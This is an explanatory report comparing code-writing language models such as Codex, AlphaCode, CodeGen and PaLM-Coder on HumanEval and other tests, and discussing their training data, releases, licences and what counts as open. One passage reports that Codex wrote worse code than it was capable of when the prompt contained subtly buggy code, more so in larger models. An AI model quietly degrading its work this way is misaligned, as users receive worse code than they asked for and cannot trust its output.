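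AlphaCode's gain from generating more programs depended on testing them against the examples that contest organisers put in every problem statement. When DeepMind instead picked ten programs at random, the score stayed flat however many the model had generated. A programmer who describes a task without examples or tests would therefore gain little from the extra programs. Even with filtering and clustering, AlphaCode often failed to submit a correct program that it had written.

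Li and colleagues changed the problem statements to test whether AlphaCode, with its many attempts, was mostly guessing. For a group of problems where 17 percent of the smaller model's programs were correct, the share fell to 0.1 percent when the statement described the opposite task, so the programs clearly depended on the statement. For another group, simpler wording raised the share from 3 to 16 percent, which suggests that understanding a long story was a large part of the difficulty. The researchers also found that the passages AlphaCode's correct programs shared with its training data were mostly standard code for reading input, and that human contestants' programs had a similar overlap with the data.

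AlphaCode was still weak at problems that needed a longer plan. When it generated 10,000 programs per problem, the largest model solved 25 percent of those tagged "greedy", where a program repeatedly takes the best immediate step, but only 9 percent of those that needed dynamic programming.

By 2026, AI systems had overtaken the best human contestants. An OpenAI system won both divisions of that year's AtCoder World Tour Finals and solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists in the algorithm division could, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that another system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants,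 the best of whom scored 498.27.

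## How did the models' scores compare, and what explains the differences?

The models solved between 4 and 47 percent of the 164 Python problems in OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark with one attempt per problem (pass@1). The table lists the largest version of each model with a published score, in order of pass@1. Pass@100 is the share of problems for which at least one of a hundred generated programs works.

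| Model | Parameters | pass@1 (%) | pass@100 (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot | 1.5 billion | 3.6 | 15.0 | Carnegie Mellon |
| PolyCoder | 2.7 billion | 5.6 | 17.7 | Carnegie Mellon |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4 | 21.4 | OpenAI |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6 | 27.7 | OpenAI |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 14.0 | 47.3 | Google |
| InCoder | 6.7 billion | 15.2 | 47.0 | Meta |
| AlphaCode (stripped-down version) | 1.1 billion | 17.1 | 45.3 | DeepMind |
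| PaLM | 540 billion | 26.2 | 76.2 | Google |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8 | 72.3 | OpenAI |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1 billion | 29.3 | 75.0 | Salesforce |
| code-cushman-001 | Probably 12 billion | 33.5 | 77.4 | Microsoft |
| PaLM-Coder | 540 billion | 36.0 | 88.4 | Google |
| code-davinci-001 | Not published | 39.0 | 84.1 | Microsoft |
| code-davinci-002 | Not published | 47.0 | 92.1 | Microsoft |

Xu and colleagues left GPT-NeoX-20B out of their HumanEval tests because it was too large for their budget. Its published scores are 15.4 percent for pass@1 and 41.2 percent for pass@100.

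Size alone doesn't explain the differences in score. The Codex model with 2.5 billion parameters solved 21.4 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, almost four times as many as PolyCoder, which is slightly larger. LaMDA is 20 times the size of InCoder and did about as well.

### How comparable the scores are

Most developers tested their own models, but OpenAI published no HumanEval scores in the Codex paper for the three models from its API. The usual figures for them come from *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), in which a Microsoft team changed the test slightly. The team deleted the few worked examples that a HumanEval problem normally includes. For pass@1, they also had each model always pick its most probable token, while most other teams sampled many programs and averaged the results.

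The team also ran the API models on the original problems, with the examples left in. On these, code-davinci-002 scored 47.6 percent instead of 47.0, and code-cushman-001 scored 31.7 instead of 33.5. The difference was largest for code-davinci-001, which scored 34.8 percent with the examples and 39.0 without them, so it would rank below PaLM-Coder on the original problems.

Microsoft reran two open models and got scores close to, but slightly higher than, those their makers had reported. InCoder scored 16.4 percent, compared with the 15.2 percent Meta reported, and CodeGen-Mono scored 29.7 percent, compared with Salesforce's 29.3 percent. A gap of one or two points in the table therefore means little, and the small number of problems adds further uncertainty.

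The Codex paper, by Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, contains some small inconsistencies. According to the abstract, GPT-J solved 11.4 percent of the problems and Codex solved 70.2 percent with a hundred attempts, but the paper's table lists 11.6 and 72.3 percent. Later papers generally copy the table. The text also describes GPT-J as roughly equal to the Codex model with 300 million parameters, while the table's caption places it between that model and the one with 85 million. The caption is more accurate, since the larger model scored 13.2 percent and the smaller one 8.2.

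### From a hundred attempts to one

The models' ranking sometimes differs between the two columns of scores. PaLM scored lower than Codex with one attempt but higher with a hundred. A high pass@100 shows that a model can write a correct program within a hundred attempts, but a user still has to find it among them.

The Microsoft team tried to close this gap by having each model write its own tests. Their method, also called CodeT, gives the model the problem again with the start of a test to complete. The model writes up to 500 tests per problem. Software then runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same ones. Each group's score is the number of tests it passes times the square root of the number of programs in it. For example, nine programs that all pass the same 40 tests score 120, while a lone program that passes 60 tests scores 60. The software submits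 a program from the highest-scoring group. The reasoning is the same as for AlphaCode's clusters of programs.

This raised code-davinci-002 from 47.0 to 65.8 percent, CodeGen-Mono from 29.7 to 36.7 and InCoder from 16.4 to 20.6. The strongest model gained most, which Chen and colleagues at Microsoft attribute to the higher quality of its tests. The number of tests can't be the main reason, because InCoder wrote about as many usable ones as code-davinci-002 did. The lead of code-davinci-002 over CodeGen-Mono grew from 17 points to 29, so single-attempt scores may understate how far apart two models are once developers build better software around them.

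### The amount of Python

The simplest explanation for the ranking is that models trained on more Python do better on a Python test. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's models. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, but solved 28.8 percent after further training on 100 billion tokens of Python.

Even a little code in the training data raised scores. GPT-Neo, trained on a corpus with about 8 percent code, solved 6.4 percent of the problems, while GPT models of similar size solved almost none.

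Comparing GPT-J with Codex shows how much computation the right training data can save. Based on interpolation between the Codex sizes, a Codex model with roughly 200 million parameters would match GPT-J's pass@1, and one with about 140 million would match its pass@100. GPT-J is at least 30 times as large as either, and training it took about 20 times as much computation as training the 300-million-parameter Codex, even counting the general training that Codex started from. But only about 4 billion of GPT-J's training tokens were Python, compared with 100 billion for Codex.

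CodeParrot fits this explanation less well. It trained on 26 billion tokens of Python, six times as many as GPT-Neo, but solved only 3.6 percent of the problems. The smaller CodeParrot, with 110 million parameters, scored 3.8 percent, so the larger model's extra size didn't improve its score. Xu and colleagues suggest that training only on Python may have limited it. That seems unlikely to be the only reason, since the 85-million-parameter Codex also specialised in Python and scored more than twice as high. Codex had four times as many Python tokens and started from a trained GPT model, and OpenAI had more resources for tuning the training settings. The published results don't show which of these mattered most.

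### CodeGen's three stages

Salesforce kept a copy of CodeGen after each of its three training stages, so comparing the copies shows what each kind of data added. The table gives pass@1 percentages on HumanEval from Nijkamp and colleagues.

| Parameters | After the Pile | After code in six languages | After Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 2.1 | 6.7 | 12.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 6.7 | 14.5 | 23.7 |
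| 6.1 billion | 10.4 | 18.2 | 26.1 |
| 16.1 billion | 14.2 | 18.3 | 29.3 |

Every stage improved every model. With a hundred attempts per problem, the largest model went from 38 to 51 and then 75 percent.

Most of the gain must have come from the change of data rather than from the extra training that each stage added. Salesforce didn't test this directly by training a version for the same length of time on the Pile alone, but the table allows a rough check, because a larger model also uses more computation. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 23.7 percent after all three stages. The 16.1-billion-parameter model scored only 14.2 percent after the first stage, which alone took more than six times as much computation as the smaller model's entire training. The smallest model, after all three stages, came within two points of the largest model after one, with about a hundredth of the computation.

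The contribution of code in other languages is harder to determine because the second stage also included Python. If Python's share of the Pile tokens was the same as for GPT-J, the 6.1-billion-parameter model processed about 7 billion Python tokens in the first stage. It processed about 49 billion in the second stage and 300 billion in the third. The running total therefore grew about eightfold in the second stage and about sixfold in the third, and the score rose by about eight points each time. The added Python could explain the whole gain in the second stage, though code in the other languages may also have helped.

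Results on the team's multi-turn benchmark, where a model writes a program over several instructions, also leave the value of the second stage in doubt. The largest model's pass rate fell from 30.3 to 26.3 percent after that stage, which trained it on six languages, then rose to 47.3 percent after the Python stage.

### Code that resembles the test

A model's score depends on the kind of Python in its training data as well as the amount. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that Codex scored lower because HumanEval problems require short, self-contained functions, while much of the Python on GitHub is different material, such as class definitions, configuration files and scripts.

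They therefore put together about 50,000 training problems in the style of the test. Around 10,000 came from programming contest and interview practice sites. For the rest, they ran the automatic tests of open-source projects and recorded each function's inputs and outputs, which they could then use to check Codex's attempts to write the same function. They had Codex try each problem a hundred times and discarded those it never solved, since these were probably ambiguous or too hard.

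Training on these problems raised the largest Codex model's score from 28.8 to 37.7 percent and used less than a tenth as many tokens as the main training on code. The average gain across model sizes was 6.5 points for pass@1 and 15.1 points for pass@100. By comparison, making Codex ten times as large added roughly ten points to pass@1 for models above 85 million parameters.

Google researchers found a similar effect with computational notebooks, which combine code, text and results. *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks* (Yin, Li et al., 2022) presents 1,082 problems that require a model to write the next piece of code in a notebook. Given five attempts per problem, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters, already trained further on Python, solved 58.8 percent of the problems based on existing GitHub notebooks. After more training on notebooks, it solved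 64.6 percent. On new problems that the team commissioned for the study, its score rose from 21.4 to 30.6 percent.

The same effect can reverse the order of two models. At similar sizes, CodeGen-Multi, the version of CodeGen before its Python training stage, scored three points higher than InCoder on HumanEval with one attempt and two points lower with a hundred. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) describes the two as roughly equal on that benchmark. On the existing notebook problems, however, InCoder solved 41.3 percent with five attempts and CodeGen-Multi 28.0 percent. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the notebooks in InCoder's training data. HumanEval rankings therefore partly reflect how similar each model's training data was to HumanEval.

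### Size against data

With the data held constant, larger models did better. The smallest Codex, with 12 million parameters, solved 2 percent of the problems, compared with 28.8 percent for the largest. Google's PaLM models also improved steadily with size:

| PaLM model | pass@1 (%) | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3.6 | 18.7 |
| 62 billion | 15.9 | 46.3 |
| 540 billion | 26.2 | 76.2 |

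However, a developer with a limited budget has to choose between a larger model and more training on code. Yin and colleagues give the best evidence on this choice. Before training on notebooks, they trained the 62-billion-parameter PaLM on 64 billion tokens of Python, about seven times as much as Google had used for PaLM-Coder. They then compared this model with PaLM-Coder on three tests.

| Test | PaLM-Coder, 540 billion | PaLM with more Python, 62 billion |
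|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 100 attempts | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| MBPP, 80 attempts | 80.8% | 86.0% |
| Transcoder, 25 attempts | 82.5% | 86.4% |

The smaller model scored higher on all three tests, though its lead on HumanEval was only about five problems. Transcoder tests translation of functions from one programming language to another, so the extra Python apparently did not hurt performance in other languages.

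Besides the Python, general training data may also explain the result, since the 62-billion-parameter model had trained on 1.3 trillion tokens of it and the larger model on 780 billion. By the Chinchilla standard, that was about the right amount for the smaller model's size and far too little for the larger model's. The comparison therefore supports adding training data of both kinds rather than parameters, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Python. Whatever the cause, the smaller model used computation more efficiently, since its whole training took only about a fifth as much. Yin and colleagues report no HumanEval score for a single attempt, the measure that matters more to most users.

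### Matching Codex with less Python

Before any extra training on Python, PaLM came within about three points of the 12-billion-parameter Codex on pass@1 and scored four points higher on pass@100, although its training data contained 50 times less Python. Narang and Chowdhery cite the result as support for earlier findings that larger models are more sample efficient, meaning they learn more from each example.

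Other models with little Python in their training data fit this pattern. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 11.6 percent; GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, scored 15.4 percent; and PaLM, with 540 billion, scored 26.2 percent. PaLM probably had less Python in its training data than GPT-J, so its much higher score is most likely due to its size.

Although PaLM was trained on fifty times less Python than Codex, it was trained on more code overall. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Software Engineering* reports that PaLM's training data included 196 GB of source code, compared with 159 GB in Codex's corpus. Most of PaLM's code was in other languages, but much of what a model learns from a loop in Java also applies to a loop in Python, so PaLM needed little Python.

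Although PaLM learned efficiently from examples, training it took an estimated total of nearly 90 times as many operations as training Codex, including the GPT-3 stage. This would be a poor way to build a model only for Python, but Google was building a general model, which learned to program as part of the same training.

### Does ordinary text help?

Xu and colleagues also concluded from the scores that training on ordinary text may make a model better at programming. PolyCoder, trained only on code, solved 5.6 percent of the problems, while the GPT-Neo model of the same size, trained mostly on text, solved 6.4 percent. The researchers suggested that text about software, such as the questions and answers on Stack Exchange, may be crucial for larger models.

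A model's grasp of English plausibly affects its HumanEval score, because each problem begins with an English description that the model has to understand before it can write the program. Nijkamp and colleagues found that CodeGen was better at predicting the wording of problems it could solve than of those it couldn't. For the smallest Python version, the average perplexity of the problem text was 3.8 for solved problems and 5.2 for unsolved ones. But harder problems may also have less predictable descriptions, so this doesn't prove that a better understanding of English would have led to more solutions.

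The comparison with GPT-Neo is weak evidence for the value of training on text. The pass@1 scores differ by little more than one problem. GPT-Neo was also trained on about 70 percent more Python and had far more training overall. Xu and colleagues mention the difference in Python.

Among the smaller models, PolyCoder did better than GPT-Neo. PolyCoder with 160 million parameters solved 2.1 percent of the problems, and GPT-Neo with 125 million solved 0.8 percent. At around 400 million parameters, PolyCoder solved 3.0 percent and GPT-Neo 0.9 percent. Xu and colleagues interpret GPT-Neo's lead at 2.7 billion parameters as a sign that larger models need text as well as code. But PolyCoder's short training held back its largest version most, which would produce the same pattern.

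OpenAI tested the effect of text more directly and found that starting from a GPT-3 model sped up Codex's training but did not improve the final model. Chen and colleagues give no scores for this comparison, so we cannot tell how small a difference they could have detected. Still, it isolates the effect of text much better than comparing two models from different teams.

The two findings can both be right, because OpenAI's Python corpus may have been large enough to make general text unnecessary. Python files also contain a good deal of English in comments, often right above the code they describe, so a model trained on 100 billion tokens of Python has many examples from which to learn how descriptions relate to programs. A model trained on much less code may have more to gain from other text. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM is a possible example. Without any extra Python training, it solved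 49.7 percent of the existing notebook problems with five attempts, slightly more than the largest CodeGen-Mono, which had trained on hundreds of billions of Python tokens. However, PaLM was almost four times as large, so the difference can't be attributed to text alone.

Training on text may also help with skills that HumanEval doesn't test, such as understanding a long or vague request.

### How far open models lagged behind closed ones

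The gap between open and closed models in 2022 depends on which Codex model is used for comparison. CodeGen's largest Python model, released in March 2022, scored 29.3 percent on HumanEval, while the Codex model OpenAI described in July 2021 scored 28.8 percent. By this measure, open-weight models were about eight months behind.

OpenAI released code-davinci-002 in the same month as CodeGen, and that model solved 47 percent of the problems. Open-weight models had still not matched it fourteen months later, in May 2023, when BigCode's StarCoder scored 33.6 percent, or 40.8 with a specially written prompt. A 16-billion-parameter model that Salesforce built on CodeGen reached 35.0 percent, above code-cushman-001 but below code-davinci-002. The best model available through the API was therefore more than a year ahead, although someone who read only the published papers would have thought the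 open models had caught up.

The API models also led on other tests, by varying amounts. On Salesforce's multi-turn benchmark, the three API models scored between 55 and 60 percent in November 2022, compared with 47 percent for CodeGen. On MBPP, Google's set of basic Python problems, Nijkamp and colleagues list CodeGen at 35.3 percent and code-cushman-001 at 45.9 percent. Much of that gap came from differences in test conditions. When Chen and colleagues at Microsoft tested both models the same way, CodeGen scored 42.4 percent, 3.5 points behind code-cushman-001.

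The notebook problems suggest that code-davinci-002 had a larger lead on unfamiliar tasks. With five attempts per problem, it solved 66 percent of the problems taken from existing GitHub notebooks, while CodeGen-Mono solved 47 percent. On the new problems, it solved 36 percent, three times CodeGen-Mono's 12 percent. The new problems were harder, and some of the existing notebooks may have been in the models' training data, which would have raised scores on the first set.

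By late 2026, the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed by at least one estimate. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which covers only cybersecurity, is close to the eight months between Codex and CodeGen.

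These estimates use much broader tests than HumanEval's 164 problems, so the fall from eight months to three is only a rough measure of change. Raschka's figure also excludes unreleased models. Google never released PaLM-Coder either, and in April 2022 it scored about seven points higher on HumanEval than the best open-weight model.

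## Which models were released, and what did each release include?

Of the ten models compared here, outsiders could download six, use one through an API, and only read about the other three. Several developers published a model's weights but withheld its training data, or published a test and withheld everything else. How far open models lagged behind closed ones therefore depends partly on what counts as open.

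### The parts of a release

In a paper, developers describe how they built a model, in as much detail as they choose to give. They may offer access to the model through an API or as downloadable weights, which need code to arrange them into a network and split text into the right tokens. To rebuild the model, another team would need the training code, the training corpus and enough computing power. An evaluation set lets others repeat the tests. A licence sets out what people may do with each of these, including whether companies may use them in products.

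| Model | Access to the model | Training code | Training corpus | New test published | Licence for commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | API, until March 2023 | No | No | HumanEval | None for the model itself; API terms |
| AlphaCode | None | No | Contest problems only | CodeContests | None |
| PaLM-Coder | None | No | No | None | None |
| Google's 137-billion-parameter model | None | No | No | MBPP | None |
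| GPT-J | Weights | Yes | Yes | None | Apache 2.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Weights | Yes | Yes | None | Apache 2.0 |
| CodeParrot | Weights | Yes | Yes | None | Apache 2.0 |
| PolyCoder | Weights | Yes, EleutherAI's | List of files | Code files in 12 languages | MIT |
| CodeGen | Weights | Yes | Two of three parts | Multi-turn benchmark | BSD |
| InCoder | Weights | General toolkit only | No | None | None; non-commercial licence |

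All six downloadable models came with code to run them. Eight of the ten models have a research paper. Hugging Face described CodeParrot in a blog post and a textbook chapter instead, and EleutherAI never wrote a paper on GPT-J. GPT-NeoX-20B's design is almost identical to GPT-J's, but *GPT NeoX 20B* describes it by comparison with GPT-3, explaining that GPT-J had no standard reference.

EleutherAI's releases were the most complete. It published GPT-NeoX-20B's final weights, the training and evaluation code, and about 150 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 training steps. The training corpus, the Pile, was already public.

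### Tests without models

OpenAI and DeepMind did not release their models but published the tests they had written for them. The repository for OpenAI's *HumanEval* contains 164 problems and software that runs generated programs against unit tests. Because generated programs may be harmful, OpenAI disabled the line that executes them, so that users would read a warning before enabling it. OpenAI released the problems under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

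Publishing the test also helped OpenAI. Other teams adopted it and so reported their results next to those of a model they couldn't examine.

DeepMind released more. Its *CodeContests* repository contains about 3 GiB of problems from five contest websites, with tests and both correct and incorrect human solutions, as well as software for running programs against the tests. DeepMind fine-tuned AlphaCode on the training part of this dataset, but did not release the 715 GB of GitHub code it used for pre-training.

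The data availability statement in the AlphaCode paper is misleading. Li and colleagues at DeepMind write that the datasets used in the experiments are available on GitHub. These seem to include the GitHub code used for pre-training, but the repository holds only the contest data. A fuller deposit followed in December 2022, but the contents listed in *AlphaCode data materials* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) include neither the model weights nor the pre-training corpus.

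Unusually, the deposit includes the researchers' own judgements of whether programs that passed the HumanEval and APPS tests were correct. DeepMind based its estimates of how often wrong programs pass on these judgements, so anyone who doubts the estimates can recheck the programs.

DeepMind allows commercial use of CodeContests, with credit. However, contestants wrote the solutions and other organisations collected many of the problems, and DeepMind makes no promises about the rights to such third-party material. A company training a product on the data would have to check those rights itself.

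### Weights without the full corpus

Salesforce published the CodeGen weights, its training library Jaxformer and its multi-turn benchmark. Of CodeGen's three training corpora, the Pile was already public, and another team could build something close to the second from Google's BigQuery collection. Salesforce does not appear to have released the third, BigPython. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023), the paper on BigCode's first large model, describes BigPython as proprietary.

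BigPython is the corpus outsiders would most want to see, because training on it raised CodeGen's HumanEval scores so much. Salesforce released the model's weights from before and after this training, so anyone can measure how much it improved the model. But without the corpus itself, outsiders can't search it for copies of the test problems.

PolyCoder is a borderline case of open training data because Carnegie Mellon published the path and hash of each training file, but not the 254 GB of code. Li and colleagues at BigCode count it among the few code models whose training data is open. Researchers can use the hashes to check whether a particular file was in the training data and, if so, exclude it from a new test. Rebuilding the corpus is harder because it requires downloading about 147,000 repositories again, and owners will have deleted or renamed some of them since 2021.

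Carnegie Mellon trained its model with the toolkit that EleutherAI had already published and used for GPT-NeoX. Meta trained InCoder with Fairseq, its own general toolkit, which was also public, but Meta released less with InCoder than Carnegie Mellon did with its model. Fried and colleagues posted instructions with InCoder that include example programs for filling gaps and a note that code to reproduce the paper's results was "coming soon". The note was still there when an indexing service copied the page in January 2024, 21 months after the release. By then OpenAI had published its own software for running the infilling tests.

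On the project's website, Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) link to both sizes of InCoder and describe its roughly 200 GB of training data, but they don't offer the data for download. Li and colleagues at BigCode complain that Meta gave only "high-level details" of how it collected and filtered the data for its models. That seems harsh for InCoder, because its paper lists the accepted licences, the filters and the amount of code in each language. However, readers can't use this description to look up a particular file.

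### What the licences allowed

Five of the six downloadable models have permissive licences, so a company may build them into a paid product.

InCoder's licence is Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0 (CC BY-NC 4.0). People may copy and adapt the model with credit, but not for commercial advantage or payment. A university could fine-tune InCoder and share the result, while a start-up could not sell an autocomplete tool based on it. The position of a programmer who uses InCoder privately and then sells the resulting program is less clear, because the licence covers the model and was not written with a model's output in mind. (It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a file of weights at all, and a licence of this kind depends on copyright.)

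Meta trained InCoder only on code whose licences allow commercial use, but released the model on terms that forbid it. The instructions include no reason for the restriction.

### Why OpenAI and DeepMind kept their weights

OpenAI had explained its general policy in June 2020, when it launched its API with GPT-3. It gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing weights: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could run such large models, and the company could cut off anyone who misused the API, which it could not do once someone had downloaded the weights.

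In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI recommend several safeguards that work only if the owner controls access to the model: reviewing users, restricting what they may build, watching for abuse and limiting how many requests each user can send. OpenAI applied some of these when it opened the private beta in August 2021, promising to expand "as quickly as we can safely". Would-be users joined a waiting list, and OpenAI wrote in its FAQ that it would favour promising applications within its guidelines and people likely to explore the model in "broad, novel, and safe ways".

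The paper analyzes the risks of Codex in detail. In one experiment, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code, and the gap was wider in larger models. The researchers also worried that beginners would trust wrong suggestions and that Codex would write insecure programs. These problems arise just as easily when someone uses the model through an API, so none of them is a reason to keep the weights private.

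Deliberate misuse is a better reason to withhold the weights. Chen and colleagues expected that more capable models might help criminals write malware that keeps changing its form to escape detection, and they thought monitoring and rate limits could contain this in the near term. Judging by their own tests, though, the Codex models of 2021 did not make malware materially easier to write, so the safety argument for withholding those weights was weak. Withholding weights makes more sense as a habit to establish before stronger models arrive. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in doing so.

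DeepMind's list of risks for AlphaCode is similar. Li and colleagues add that people could use such a system to cheat in programming contests or job interviews, and that in the long run coding ability might lead to systems that rewrite and improve themselves. They don't mention the decision to withhold the weights when they discuss risks, but DeepMind (2022) did say it published the contest data to help others build on its results. In *Programming Is Hard*, a paper on teaching programming, Becker, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues (2022) note that AlphaCode was not available "as an API or otherwise". They contrast this with Codex, which students could use for free through GitHub Copilot.

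### The case for release

The PolyCoder and CodeGen teams argued for open models mainly on grounds of cost. Xu and colleagues write that keeping the strongest models private limits research by organisations with little money. They quote an earlier article, co-written by one of them, arguing that training the best models had become "way beyond the resources of virtually all academic labs". Nijkamp and colleagues point out that only a few institutions could afford to train a model that competed with Codex, and that no such model was openly available.

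EleutherAI answered the safety argument in *GPT NeoX 20B*. Its researchers complain that large language models had become "things people train and publish about, but do not actually release". They accept that a release may speed up work on more capable models, but argue that safety researchers outside a few companies need models to study. As evidence, they cite papers that used earlier public releases to study the flaws of language models. They also object that the companies warning of harm weren't proposing to give up the models themselves. In their view, a company or government rich enough to train such a model is far more likely to do large-scale harm with it than "a random individual".

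The point about research is strong because EleutherAI could name the papers. The comparison with a random individual is less convincing. A release gives the model to everyone at once, so what matters is how much harm the most malicious of them could do, and a typical person's behaviour is little evidence of that. The argument also leaves out OpenAI's 2020 point that nobody can take back a downloaded file.

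Withholding Codex's weights could delay misuse of a model that strong by only a few months, until the openly released CodeGen matched the published Codex. Nijkamp and colleagues warned that CodeGen might write programs with security holes and advised against using it in applications until someone had dealt with such risks, but its BSD licence doesn't require users to follow that advice.

Running a model can require expensive hardware even when its weights are free. The weights of GPT-NeoX-20B take up 40 gigabytes, more than any single consumer graphics card of the time could hold. EleutherAI recommended two high-end gaming cards or one professional card, and said that fine-tuning needed much more. The largest PolyCoder fits into less than 6 gigabytes.

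In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model for misuse in biology and hacking to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. This tested the risk of releasing a model's weights more directly than anything in the debate of 2021 and 2022.

### Loose uses of "open source"

Open-source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, and a licence to use, change and share it for any purpose. The term "open source" fits language models badly because a user can alter a model's weights by fine-tuning, but can't read them to find out how the model works or what data it was trained on.

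Many researchers have called any model with downloadable weights open-source. Xu and colleagues, for example, sort code models into "open source" and "not open-source" in a chart. InCoder would qualify by that standard, but it would not meet the usual definition of open-source software because it bans commercial use.

Some writers have even applied the term "open-source" to models that nobody outside the company could download. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis*, a 2025 survey by Jelodar, Meymani and Razavi-Far, describes Codex as "an open-source, GPT model written in Python". Codex's weights, training code and corpus were all private. The survey's next words concern HumanEval, so the likeliest explanation is that the writers confused the model with that test's public repository, which is written in Python. The survey also calls Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder "open-source",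 and anyone can download that model's weights, so a reader could easily conclude that the two models were equally available.

AlphaCode's release was also misreported. Analytics India Magazine said that DeepMind had launched the model on GitHub, and an AI-drafted summary at the top of the article repeats the claim. The article then describes what was actually on GitHub, the dataset and its code.

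Mistakes like these can mislead anyone choosing a model from a survey. They also distort comparisons between open and closed models, since a chart that counts Codex as open would show no gap between the two in 2021.

### Stricter definitions

In BigCode's StarCoder paper, Li and colleagues tried to define openness more precisely. They call a model "open-access" if its weights are public, but stress that such models differ greatly in how much their developers disclose about the data. They reserve "fully open" for projects that also publish the corpus and let outsiders audit and influence the work during development. More than 600 people took part in BigCode. Few other developers offer that kind of openness, which can't be seen from a table of downloads.

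BigCode's StarCoder is less open than the project's data. Its OpenRAIL-M licence lets anyone use and distribute the model for free, including commercially, but prohibits certain uses. StarCoder 2 has the same arrangement, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* describes the project's approach as "open, but responsible".

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. To make that possible, the developer has to publish the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The information about the data must include a list of all the publicly available training data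 and where to get it.

The definition does not require developers to release the training data itself. Its supporters pointed out that some data, such as medical records, may be legal to train on but not to share. Critics replied that nobody can properly study or rebuild a model without its data, and that the OSI had weakened the meaning of open source.

Under the OSI's definition, bans on particular uses are enough to disqualify a model. When the OSI tried out the definition on existing models, EleutherAI's Pythia passed. StarCoder 2 did not, even though BigCode had published nearly all of its data, but the OSI thought it would probably pass if BigCode changed the licence. A developer that only describes its data in detail could qualify.

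GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and CodeParrot would probably meet the definition. PolyCoder might, because it has a list of files. CodeGen would probably fail because BigPython has no such list, and InCoder's licence alone would disqualify it.

### Open-weight models since 2025

Like Salesforce with CodeGen, most leading developers of downloadable models now publish the weights under fairly generous terms and withhold at least part of the training corpus. Releases in 2025 included Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek's V3.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5, ByteDance's Seed-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss. None of the six came with its pre-training corpus, though the papers on some of them describe the data at length.

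Their licences are mostly more permissive than InCoder's. Kimi K2 has a modified MIT licence, which adds only the requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue display the model's name. Such models are now usually called "open-weight", which is more accurate than "open-source" because it doesn't imply that the training data is also available.

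A few developers still publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 with the training corpus, the code and copies of the weights from different points in training. The largest has 32 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion for Kimi K2.

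## What could researchers do with released weights that an API did not allow?

With a model's weights, researchers can fine-tune it, examine its internal calculations and run exactly the same version years later. The Codex API allowed none of this. It did let outsiders collect programs that Codex generated and see the probability it assigned to each token, which is enough for many studies, though some others require the training corpus.

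| Research task | Least access needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging programs the developer has published | None | AlphaCode's contest solutions |
| Testing a model on new problems | API | Codex on interview exercises |
| Measuring perplexity | API that returns token probabilities | Codex in twelve languages |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service run by the owner | CodeGen on a chip-design language |
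| Studying internal calculations | Weights | InCoder, CodeGen and PolyCoder |
| Searching for test problems in the training data | Training corpus | The Pile and The Stack |
| Repeating an experiment years later | A saved copy of the weights | CodeGen, but not Codex |

### AlphaCode from the outside

DeepMind gave outsiders no way to run AlphaCode, but it showed 141 of the system's programs on a website. Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) studied these programs in *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*. They kept the 22 problems for which the site had correct programs in both C++ and Python, and downloaded 31,736 human programs for the same problems from Codeforces.

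To compare two programs, the researchers split each into overlapping sequences of three tokens and calculated the share of sequences they had in common. Identical programs score 1. AlphaCode's programs scored an average of 0.56 in C++ and 0.50 in Python against the most similar human program. The only exact matches were on very easy problems. The researchers also ran the programs on the largest inputs the problems allowed. Nine of AlphaCode's 22 C++ programs took more than five seconds, according to the paper's table (the text says eight), while the most similar human programs all finished within 1.5 seconds.

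This comparison can't settle whether AlphaCode copies its training data. The human programs were other people's answers to the same problems, and a short solution can be written in only a limited number of ways. DeepMind also chose which programs to show, so they may not be typical.

### What the Codex API was enough for

An API lets researchers choose their own test problems. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) tested Codex on HumanEval and on exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. The researchers had free, privileged access to Codex and warned that cost could stop others from repeating the work.

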